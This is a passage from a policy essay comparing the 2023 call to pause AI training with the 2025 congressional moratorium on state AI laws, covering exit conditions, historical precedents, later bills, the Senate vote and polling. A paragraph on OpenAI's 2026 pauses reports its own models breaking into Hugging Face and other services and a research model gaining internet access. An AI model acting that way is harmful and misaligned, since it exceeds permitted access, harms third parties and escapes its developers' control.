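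The pause was also narrower. It applied only to the largest training runs, while a halt on all new state AI laws would have blocked rules on chatbots and health insurance as well. The least that Thierer wanted from Congress was a halt on new state laws for only the most powerful models, which would have matched the pause more closely. That halt would have stopped SB 53 and the RAISE Act but not most of the other AI laws of 2025.

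The pause would have let less advanced laboratories catch up, since a rival of OpenAI could have spent the six months training a model as powerful as GPT-4. By contrast, a halt on only new state laws would have prevented Ohio from copying Utah's disclosure rule, even while Utah continued to enforce it.

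## How long, and until what

Supporters of both moratoria asked people to accept a large change partly because it was temporary. Six months without larger training runs, or ten years without enforcement of state AI laws, is easier to accept than a permanent ban, provided that the halt really ends. It can end in several ways:

- An *end date* lifts the halt on a fixed day, whatever has happened by then. Everybody can plan around it, but the problem that prompted the halt may be no nearer a solution.
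- An *exit condition* lifts the halt when something becomes true, for instance when a developer has shown that a system is safe. Somebody has to judge whether that has happened, and a condition that nobody can meet makes the halt permanent.
- A *substitute rule* replaces whatever the halt removed, as when a federal safety standard takes the place of state laws. If the substitute is good, the length of the halt matters much less.

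The House text had an end date but no exit condition or substitute rule. The pause letter is harder to classify. It had no end date, because six months was only a minimum. Its demand for confidence in new systems looks like an exit condition, and the shared safety protocols would have been a substitute rule. But the signatories never said that laboratories could resume training once the protocols existed, or who would decide whether that confidence was justified.

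### Six months and ten years

The Future of Life Institute admitted in its FAQs that building the institutions it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Its "central hope" was that the companies would use the break to agree on a safer way to proceed, and that the pause would help "channel the political will" for everything else.

That is a sensible use of a short pause, but it leaves open what the laboratories should have done after six months. The regulators and audits would still not have existed, and nobody would have understood systems more powerful than GPT-4 much better than before.

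The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill on the most advanced models, gives some idea of how long the work takes. It would create a post at the Department of Commerce and give the official who holds it 180 days to write three sets of rules. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the rules would cover companies' safety plans, the licensing of outside assessors, and which changes to a model or plan are large enough to count. So one official would need about six months for part of the institute's list, starting only after Congress had passed the law.

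The House's ten-year moratorium was 20 times as long as the institute's proposed pause. OpenAI did not exist ten years before the House vote. If the largest training runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, as Epoch AI found they had been, they would be one million to ten million times larger after ten years. Money, chips or electricity would probably run short first, but the calculation illustrates how little legislators could have known about the technology states would face in 2034. That uncertainty was also the core of Dario Amodei's objection.

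Supporters could reply that the ten years would have bound only the states, since Congress could have repealed or replaced the moratorium at any time. They could add that a company deciding whether to build a product for the whole country needs rules that will outlast one legislative session. Both points are fair, but neither explains why the period was ten years. Supporters such as Will Rinehart and Andrew Ng would have accepted a much shorter one, and a Senate compromise cut it to five years. Nobody seems to have set the period by estimating how long Congress needed to learn.

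### How earlier halts ended

The Future of Life Institute's precedent was the biologists' halt on some recombinant DNA experiments. It began in July 1974, when Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science*, "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first might have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Berg and his colleagues wanted the halt to last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. They also called for an international meeting early the next year.

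That meeting, the Asilomar conference of February 1975, ended the halt after seven months. The participants' safety rules matched precautions to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued formal guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared disasters did not happen.

This precedent supports the institute's case more than its critics acknowledged. The halt had a condition for ending, produced a rule to replace it, and lasted about as long as the pause the institute wanted. The biologists resumed work under provisional rules 16 months before the formal guidelines came out, so a short pause can start a process that takes much longer to finish.

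The biologists, however, could name the precautions they needed, such as filtered air, sealed cabinets and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. In 2023 nobody could name the equivalents for a model more powerful than GPT-4. The National Institutes of Health could also withhold grants from researchers who ignored the guidelines, whereas nobody had similar power over Google or OpenAI.

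The two laws Adam Thierer cited as precedents have a worse record of ending. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer (2025) described them as earlier "learning period arrangements" that had let a market grow while Congress studied it.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states and cities from taxing internet access and from singling out online trade for tax. Congress set the moratorium to last three years and created a commission to study internet taxation in the meantime. The commission reported in 2000, but on the main questions it could not reach the two-thirds majority needed for a formal recommendation. Congress renewed the moratorium repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

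The Internet Tax Freedom Act began in 1998 as a three-year halt on new taxes on internet access. States that already taxed access could continue, which made the act similar to Thierer's original idea for AI, a halt on new rules only. When Congress later made the act permanent, it gave those states until the middle of 2020 to end their taxes.

Thierer mentioned that the act had become permanent and evidently saw no problem with calling it a learning period. A supporter of untaxed internet access could say that Congress tried a policy, found that it worked and kept it. That may be right, but the act's history is unlikely to reassure a state legislator who has just been told that a halt on AI laws will be temporary.

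Thierer's other example, the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, keeps a federal regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, from writing rules to protect the people aboard commercial spacecraft unless a design or practice has already caused a death, a serious injury or a dangerous near miss. Congress first set this limit to expire after eight years, in December 2012. It has extended the limit several times since, including in 2015, a year after a Virgin Galactic spacecraft broke up on a test flight, killing one of its two pilots. The limit now runs until 2028, for a total of 23 years.

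There was a legitimate reason for the extensions. American companies did not fly paying passengers with any regularity until 2021, so for most of that time regulators had little to learn from. Congress had misjudged how fast the industry would develop. An exit condition, such as a certain number of completed passenger flights, would have tied the moratorium to the industry's actual pace. With AI, Congress would be more likely to err in the other direction and set a halt that lasted longer than the lack of knowledge that justified it.

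The spaceflight law also lets regulators act once something has gone badly wrong, an exception the House left out of its moratorium. A similar exception would have let states enforce laws against kinds of AI system that had already hurt people.

All three cases suggest asking who would want the halt to end. The biologists wanted to get back to their experiments, and they decided when to do so. States and cities lost revenue under the halt on internet taxes, but Congress decided on renewal, and internet companies and their customers had good reason to ask for it. An AI pause would have resembled the DNA halt because the laboratories would have pressed for its end from the first day, although a government agency created to enforce the pause might have acquired its own interest in continuing it. The state-law moratorium would have been closer to the tax halt, since AI companies would have been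 used to its protection by the time it expired. It was therefore the more likely of the two moratoria to become permanent.

### Pausing development after 2023

Unlike the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, its October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* set no fixed time period. It called for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human ability. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such a system safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for doing so.

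The new proposal was narrower than the pause letter, since laboratories could keep training successors to GPT-4 as long as they stopped short of superintelligence. It also had no fixed end date, so laboratories could not resume merely by waiting, as they could have after the letter's six months. But a scientific consensus that included both Max Tegmark and Yann LeCun is hard to imagine, and the institute did not say which scientists would count, how many would have to agree, or how anyone would measure public support.

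Researchers learn how to control a system partly by building it, as Ronald Bailey argued in 2023. If nobody is allowed to build a superintelligence, scientists may never agree that it is safe, and the ban would then be permanent. Researchers could learn something from weaker systems, but they would have to trust that the lessons applied to a superintelligence. Whether a permanent ban would be bad depends on how dangerous superintelligence is, and someone who thinks it could end human control would want one.

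OpenAI, which had rejected the pause letter, paused some of its own training twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. It cited the July break-in by its own models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tests suggesting that a coming model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the break-in also reached four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

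OpenAI mostly used conditions, rather than the two-week period, to decide when work could restart. It checked training and testing jobs one at a time, and many had to wait until engineers had moved them to better protected systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold when it made the announcement. The company also wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training", meaning evidence that a model acts as its developers intend.

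After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models. In a November statement, "Managing frontier AI risk", it said it had since cut live internet access from its most advanced training.

These pauses are partial evidence against Sundar Pichai's doubt that one company could stop while others carried on. OpenAI stopped, though only for about two weeks at a time, and remained one of the leading laboratories. But it set its own conditions and decided when it had met them, whereas the pause letter's signatories wanted outside experts to audit the laboratories. OpenAI's conditions also dealt largely with whether it could contain its models, while the signatories had asked the harder question of whether anyone should build such models yet.

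Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed going much further in September 2026, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI", a November article in the magazine Reason, which opposes the bill, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. On this description, the bill's central ban would last until Congress repealed it, unlike the Future of Life Institute's conditional ban. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI systems that build better AI systems.

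### Blocking state laws after July 2025

Supporters of preemption tried again within months of their defeat in the Senate. In November 2025 President Trump told Congress to "put it in the NDAA", the annual defence bill, or to pass a separate bill. Republicans in Congress had persuaded him to delay an executive order while they looked for a bill to which they could add the measure, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. They did not find one, and he signed the order in December.

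A president cannot displace state law by executive order, so Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. In *Statement*, a post for the Future of Life Institute, Jones (2026) called the order "fairly weak" without Congress. The order had no end date, no exit condition and no federal standard to replace the laws it targeted, although Trump asked his advisers to draft a proposal for one.

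That proposal came in March 2026, when the White House published its recommendations to Congress and again asked for preemption. Jones read it as a request to "codify the moratorium". Michael Kleinman, the institute's head of US policy, objected to federal preemption "without meaningful guardrails", which suggests that a better offer would have included such guardrails. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also had a draft that month, the Trump America AI Act. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes it as an attempt to replace at least some state laws with a national standard.

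The administration also had some success without a statute. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, sponsored a 2026 bill on the most advanced AI models. The White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, and the bill died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator and will join the senate himself. The letter had no legal force, but it also had no expiry date, and it gave people in Utah nothing in place of the bill.

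The most serious redesign came from Jay Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium in the House, and Lori Trahan, who had criticised it. On 4 June 2026 they published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but leave states free to regulate how people use them.

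In return, the largest developers would have federal duties. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. Breaking the safety rules could cost it up to $1 million a day. Independent assessors would check whether its precautions were good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Department of Commerce, would license the assessors. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, which had $15 million.

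According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the three-year limit would force Congress "to remain engaged on this issue". Trahan had worried that the moratorium would let Congress put off legislating, and she used an end date to prevent that. It might work, but the 1998 internet tax act also had an end date, and Congress mainly responded by renewing it. Trahan's version is better because it also sets federal duties, and its end date applies only to preemption. If Congress did nothing after three years, states could legislate again and the federal duties would remain.

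The draft offered better substitutes for some state laws than for others. It would have replaced California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law with national duties much like their own, which state attorneys general could help enforce. But California also requires large AI companies to mark AI-generated images, audio and video, and the draft would have replaced part of that law with voluntary federal standards. It would also have ended California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, keeping disclosure duties only for the largest companies.

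Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft arguably met that test on SB 53 but failed it on AI-generated media. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the states' minimum into a federal maximum. Even a federal substitute that matches today's state laws can become outdated, and the draft would have barred states from adding to it for three years. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but thought Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

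### Both kinds of halt in one bill

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the part of their draft on advanced models and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. One provision would let the federal government stop a company from developing or using a dangerous model, and another, designed very differently, would stop states from passing certain AI laws.

The Secretary of Commerce could halt work on a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text of the bill, sets out the steps:

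1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. It lapses after 45 days at most.
2. The company can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, which lapses after 90 days. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and needs a new written finding, based on the facts at that time.
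4. Every order has to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the company meets the criteria or the danger has passed.

A renewable 90-day order combines an end date with an exit condition. The end date keeps a halt from continuing through neglect, and renewal can keep a dangerous model out of use after the 90 days have passed. The Secretary could in principle renew an order forever, but would have to justify it with a new finding about four times a year. Congress never had to make such a finding when it extended the limit on spaceflight rules.

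The July bill is also far from what the pause letter asked for. The Secretary could halt one company's model while its rivals carried on. The government would bear the burden of proof, whereas Tegmark wanted developers to bear it. The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer, so the Secretary could not have halted them. The bill lets officials raise that threshold by rule, but a fixed threshold that is too high becomes outdated much as a fixed date does.

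The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas that it covers itself: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children from it. The ban apparently has no end date, since the three-year limit is missing from the summary of the bill. Removing the limit makes some sense, because a national standard that replaces only its state equivalents has less need to expire. But without the limit, Congress would not have to review whether the standard was still good enough.

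The narrower preemption won over some critics. In the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, a collection of favourable comments, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the bill the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. The same page includes a good objection from the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Officials would need months to write the federal rules and license assessors, so state laws that lapsed on the first day would leave a gap. The institute's proposal would give the states an exit condition, under which they would give up a power only once the federal government was using it.

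| Proposal | End date | Exit condition | Substitute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause letter (March 2023)** | None, with a minimum of six months | Confidence in safety, without a test | Safety protocols, not yet written |
| **House moratorium (May 2025)** | Ten years | None | None |
| **Superintelligence statement (October 2025)** | None | Scientific consensus and public support | None |
| **Executive order (December 2025)** | None | None | None, though Trump asked for a proposal |
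| **Obernolte–Trahan draft (June 2026)** | Three years, for preemption | None | Federal duties for the largest developers |
| **FRONTIER Act, halt on a model (July 2026)** | 45 or 90 days, with renewals | Criteria in each order | The company's corrective action |
| **FRONTIER Act, halt on state laws (July 2026)** | None in the summary | None | Federal duties in the same areas |

Both camps moved away from halts defined only by a period of time. People who wanted to restrain development turned mostly to conditions, because they worried that a halt would end too early. Those who wanted to restrain the states turned to substitutes, because they had twice failed to get a halt through Congress with nothing in its place and needed to offer something to legislators who cared about safety. The executive order and the letter to Utah, neither of which needed a vote in Congress, do not fit this pattern.

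### Congress in December 2026

None of these federal proposals has become law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

A day earlier, the Future of Life Institute and other groups had sent Senate leaders a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They asked for binding federal safety standards, compulsory independent audits and a "strong floor" that states could build on, but not for a pause. They also rejected replacing state laws with a federal standard, as Obernolte and Trahan had proposed in June, at least where the federal standard would be weaker.

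By early December the main bills had moved a long way from preempting state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals on advanced AI, none of which would preempt stronger state laws. One is a new version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan outlined on 19 November. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says they are still talking. His support mattered because he is a Republican who could have brought other supporters of the original moratorium with him. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

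Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would in effect halt the release of every new advanced model until its developer gets approval. This is close to the burden of proof that Tegmark asked for in 2023, though the pause letter was about training rather than release.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the only one of the three that directly addresses the speed of development. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's AI capabilities may grow, or limit the computing power and other inputs behind them. Such a limit would slow laboratories without stopping them, and it would be tolerable without an end date.

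The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency halts almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. At the rate Epoch AI measured, the largest training runs would grow eight- to elevenfold in that time.

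## The 99–1 vote and the opinion polls

Members of Congress voted on the state-law moratorium but never on the pause letter, while pollsters asked Americans about both. The votes and polls are fairly good evidence of which moratorium people would accept, but much weaker evidence of which one they saw as a departure from the status quo.

The House vote of 215 to 214 was on the whole budget bill. Representatives passed the bill again on 3 July, by 218 votes to 214, after the Senate removed the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Most representatives evidently cared more about the rest of the bill than about the moratorium.

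### Broadband money and a new name

Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets budget measures pass by simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. The Byrd Rule bars the use of reconciliation for provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget, and a ban on enforcing state AI laws neither raises nor spends money. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the House's ban into a condition on federal funding, as The Texas Tribune (2025) reported.

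The funding was part of the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, a $42.45 billion federal fund for extending high-speed internet. Cruz proposed adding $500 million, which states could also spend on AI infrastructure. To get the money, a state would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years. Unlike the House prohibition, the Senate version was formally an offer that states could refuse.

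Senators disagreed about how freely states could have refused the condition. Cruz said it applied only to the new $500 million. Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, argued that it could reach the whole fund. The government had already allotted the older money to the states, but the states had not yet passed it on to the companies that would build the networks. Cantwell read the bill as letting federal officials take back a state's share and attach the AI condition before paying it out again. If she was right, Utah would have had to choose between keeping its AI disclosure law and keeping $317 million.

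The version that Cruz brought to the Senate floor on the last night, printed in the official transcript of debates (Congressional Record, 2025), gives each of them some support. Only states that took some of the new $500 million would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. But if such a state broke the terms, officials could have taken back "grant funds awarded" to it, and that clause doesn't limit them to the new money.

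Axios (2025) reported that by 23 June the bill called the measure a "temporary pause" instead of a "moratorium". The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether provisions comply with the rules, had approved this version. The new name probably did not help it win approval, because the Byrd Rule is about money. Axios's sources partly credited a $25 million set-aside for negotiating bulk discounts on AI infrastructure. Cruz's office did not respond to Axios, and nobody seems to have explained the new name in public.

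The Future of Life Institute had also used the word "pause" in 2023. The word implies that the activity will start again, which was true of state enforcement, though only after ten years. It also makes the measure sound closer to the status quo than it was, since a state that took the money would have had to stop applying laws already in force. In his floor speech on 1 July, Cruz called his proposal a "moratorium", although the heading in the text was still "temporary pause".

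### The Blackburn–Cruz deal

Marsha Blackburn had planned an amendment to remove the measure, but at the end of June she dropped it in return for changes. Axios reported that the halt would last five years instead of ten, and that states could still enforce laws protecting children online or people's names, images and likenesses. Blackburn said she wanted to preserve "the progress states like Tennessee have made".

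The new wording also corrected the grammar of the House text. Read literally, the House text would have exempted a law only if its main purpose was to help AI spread and it put no requirement on AI beyond those in federal or generally applicable law. Under the new wording, either condition would have been enough.

But generally applicable laws, including the kinds on Blackburn's list, would have been exempt only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". The House version had required only that such laws treat AI like comparable technology.

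Cantwell replied in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, where she predicted that technology companies would call any effort to protect children an undue burden. She said parents, school districts and states were already suing social media companies over addictive design in thousands of cases, and she expected that the plaintiffs would now have to prove the burden was acceptable.

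R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that Blackburn's list only clarified that general law was exempt, and that states were more likely to stretch the exemption to regulate AI without naming it. According to Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the clause might produce a lot of litigation and a new kind of patchwork.

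The change was more than a clarification. "Disproportionate" is close to the House's test of equal treatment, but a law can treat every technology alike and still put an "undue" burden on one of them. Cantwell overstated her case too. The amendment did not specify who would have the burden of proof. She also warned that it would block old laws on automated sales calls, such as one that Arkansas passed in 1981, but a machine that dials numbers and plays a recording would probably not have counted as AI or as an automated decision system. The prediction of litigation seems most likely to have been right, since judges would have had to decide what "undue" meant one law at a time.

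Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than a day after making it. Insurance Journal quoted her as saying "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" until Congress passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy. She then joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole section, including the $500 million.

### From a narrow majority to 99 votes

The Senate voted at about 4:30 in the morning on 1 July, according to *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), an update from the privacy group EPIC. Cruz spoke first, saying that the deal "would have passed easily" if the other side had not backed out, and blaming outside interests from the Chinese government to Gavin Newsom. He then withdrew the five-year version. He said many of his colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter and suggested removing the ten-year version by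 voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote.

Cruz voted to strike his own measure, and so did every other supporter except perhaps one. After Blackburn withdrew her support, they had probably lost anyway, and voting to keep the moratorium would have done little except give their opponents something to use against them.

A rough count suggests that the real contest was close. Democrats and their independent allies held 47 seats, and Andrews counts four Republicans, including Blackburn, who had openly opposed the measure from the start. If those 51 senators alone had voted to strike it, the amendment would have passed 51 to 49. If Blackburn had sided with Cruz, the vote would have tied at 50 to 50, and a tied amendment fails. Other Republicans may have had private doubts, so the true opposition could have been larger. Senators cast the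 99 votes after the moratorium was already beaten, so the tally does not measure how many of them wanted to defeat it.

The ban's backers had not changed their minds either. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strike AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) names Microsoft, Meta and two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, among the supporters. Brett Guthrie, who had steered the measure through his House committee, promised after the vote to keep working for preemption.

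Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. He did not speak in the debate, and later that morning he voted against the whole bill, which makes his vote on the moratorium hard to interpret.

### What the objections were about

Only Cruz and Blackburn spoke about the measure just before the vote, so most of the 99 senators gave no reasons then. Opponents gave several kinds of reasons on the Senate floor and elsewhere, and only some were based on protections that states already had.

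Blackburn and Cantwell both made that appeal. Blackburn told the Senate that the states were the ones protecting children online and entertainers' names and likenesses. Cantwell said after the vote that senators "can't just run over good state consumer protection laws", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Both treated the moratorium as a departure from existing state law.

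Blackburn also argued that Congress had "proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology", and listed bills on privacy and digital imitations of people that it had failed to pass. This is a reason to keep state laws only until Congress does better. She later drafted a national standard of her own, so her vote in July 2025 was not a vote for leaving AI to the states permanently.

Other objections did not depend on any existing protection:

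- **Future laws.** Cantwell wanted to save bills that legislatures had not yet passed, such as a New York proposal to make chatbots give out suicide hotline numbers. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, the West Coast dockworkers' union complains that states could not enact laws to protect workers from automation.
- **Broadband money.** A senator could object to putting a state's grants at risk while having no opinion on its AI laws.
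- **Who would gain.** Cantwell called the deal "another giveaway to tech companies", a complaint she could have made even if no state had passed an AI law.

This range helps explain some odd alliances. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Shines a Light on the Ugly in Republicans’ Big Beautiful Bill*, Cantwell notes that the conservative Heritage Foundation and the left-leaning Center for American Progress were on the same side. They could agree on removing the measure without agreeing on who should regulate AI or how much.

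Senators argued openly about tax baselines during that session. John Thune, the Republican leader, said the bill was only "extending existing tax policy", and his Democratic counterpart, Chuck Schumer, called the method behind this "fake math". Cruz made no similar claim for the AI measure in his speech. He defended it as a good change that would help the United States beat China and stop Democratic states from using regulation to "mandate woke AI".

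### What pollsters asked

YouGov (2023) polled Americans on the pause less than two weeks after the letter came out, and ran a second poll within days to test its own wording. Later that April, the research group Rethink Priorities asked a similar question. The polling firm Verasight took up the idea again in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025).

The main polls on state laws came from groups that had taken a side. Opponents of the moratorium published two of them, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* (2025) and the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025). TechNet, a technology trade association that wanted Congress to override the states, published the *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025).

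| Date | Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3 April 2023** | YouGov | 20,810 adults | "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", after a sentence about the letter | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| **7–11 April 2023** | YouGov | 1,000 adult citizens | The same pause, in three wordings | 57–61% support, 19–22% oppose |
| **April 2023** | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 adults | A pause on certain kinds of AI research, with views for and against | 51% support, 25% oppose |
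| **20–22 May 2025** | Common Sense Media | 1,022 voters | A provision in the budget bill to preempt state AI regulation for ten years | 25% support, 59% oppose |
| **3–4 June 2025** | TechNet | 2,065 registered voters | "A single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own" | 71% national, 29% states |
| **18 June 2025** | Institute for Family Studies | 763 people who voted in 2024 | A law "that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years" | 18% support, 55% oppose |
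| **30 July–4 August 2025** | Verasight | 1,509 adults | "a temporary pause" on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations exist | 67% support, 16% oppose |

When pollsters asked directly about a halt, more than half of respondents supported pausing AI development, and more than half opposed stopping the states from regulating AI. Mahoning Matters, a local news site, reported that 25 per cent of respondents in the Common Sense Media poll supported the provision. Even among Republicans, 50 per cent opposed it and 31 per cent supported it.

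### How much the wording mattered

YouGov's first question told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics suspected that this pushed people towards agreeing, so in the second poll YouGov randomly gave each respondent one of three versions:

- With no background at all, 57 per cent supported a pause and 22 per cent opposed it.
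- With the original wording, 61 per cent supported it and 19 per cent opposed it.
- With the original wording plus critics' view that the letter overstated the risks and threatened useful research, 60 per cent supported it and 20 per cent opposed it.

YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. It is fair to rule out a large effect, but only about 330 people answered each version, so each figure could easily be off by five or six points.

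The original wording had drawn 69 per cent support in a poll a few days earlier, eight points more than in the experiment and a bigger gap than any between the three versions. Respondents to the earlier poll had first been asked how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence, while those in the experiment had first considered nine possible causes of human extinction, including nuclear war. These preceding questions may have mattered more than the wording.

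Rethink Priorities found the lowest support for a pause and put this down to its more neutral wording, which mentioned only that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed. Its poll also offered a neutral answer, which 20 per cent chose. Some of them would presumably have picked a side if given YouGov's options.

On state laws, the choice of question made a much bigger difference. TechNet made people choose between one national policy and 50 state policies, "even if neither is exactly right". Two weeks earlier, 73 per cent of Common Sense Media's respondents had wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, an answer that TechNet did not offer. TechNet also did not ask about blocking state laws without a national policy to replace them, which the House had voted for. Although its 71 per cent result is good evidence that people like the idea of a national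 standard, it is no evidence that they wanted the moratorium.

TechNet then reminded respondents that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills and asked about start-ups and competition with China. When it repeated the original choice, support for a national policy rose to 76 per cent, the figure it put in its summary. The summary also reports that 69 per cent agreed that a "patchwork" would entrench big AI developers, but TechNet had asked only whether keeping up with 50 sets of laws would make things harder for smaller companies.

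Common Sense Media also asked a leading question, and 81 per cent of respondents agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". When asked about the provision more plainly, only 59 per cent of the same people opposed it.

The two sides repeated their questions in November 2025, when Republicans were trying to attach preemption to the defence bill. The Institute for Family Studies found that 57 per cent opposed and 19 per cent favoured adding a provision to a military spending bill to block state AI regulation. TechNet (2025) announced in the same month that 75 per cent wanted a single national policy. Both results are close to those from June, and they are compatible, because a person can want a national policy without wanting Congress to block state laws before one exists.

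### What nobody asked

No published experiment seems to have described the same halt to different people as a "pause", a "moratorium" and a "ban". All three of YouGov's versions used "pause". The Institute for Family Studies asked about a law to "block" the states, and Common Sense Media's summary of its question uses "preempt". We therefore can't tell from these polls whether Cruz's new name would have won anyone over. Verasight's result suggests that "temporary pause" does not put people off when it applies to advanced AI, but they might react differently to a temporary pause on child safety laws.

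Pollsters also did not ask which moratorium would be the bigger change from the status quo. People who simply disliked change, and saw both proposals as changes, should have opposed both. Wariness of AI explains the results more easily, since a wary person would want laboratories to slow down and states to keep regulating, whatever the status quo was. There is separate evidence of that wariness. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, report that 58 per cent of Americans, including 54 per cent of Republicans, wanted strict government regulation of AI in April 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found three-quarters in favour of strong regulation that autumn, though the institute was campaigning for such regulation.

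Many of these opinions were probably not firm. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 72 per cent of people worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and the group warned that questions on such an unfamiliar subject can produce "pseudo-opinions", which people form only because somebody asks. The Institute for Family Studies thought Americans had not known about the state-law moratorium when the House passed it. Four weeks later, 27 per cent of the voters in its poll still answered "not sure".

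## Whether the status quo deserves a presumption

Proving that either moratorium preserved the status quo would have helped its supporters only if the status quo deserves some protection. The English theologian Richard Whately argued that it does, in a passage he added to the third edition (1830) of *Elements of Rhetoric*, a textbook on argument first published in 1828.

### Whately's rule

Whately wrote that there is a presumption in favour of every existing institution. A change is not good in itself, so whoever asks for one should give a reason. He compared institutions to a prisoner on trial, whose presumed innocence obliges the accuser to prove the charge but does not make the prisoner likely to be innocent. Likewise, the presumption does not mean that existing institutions are probably good. An institution "must stand good till some sufficient reason is adduced against it", and the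 critic has to show both that it is inconvenient and that something better is possible.

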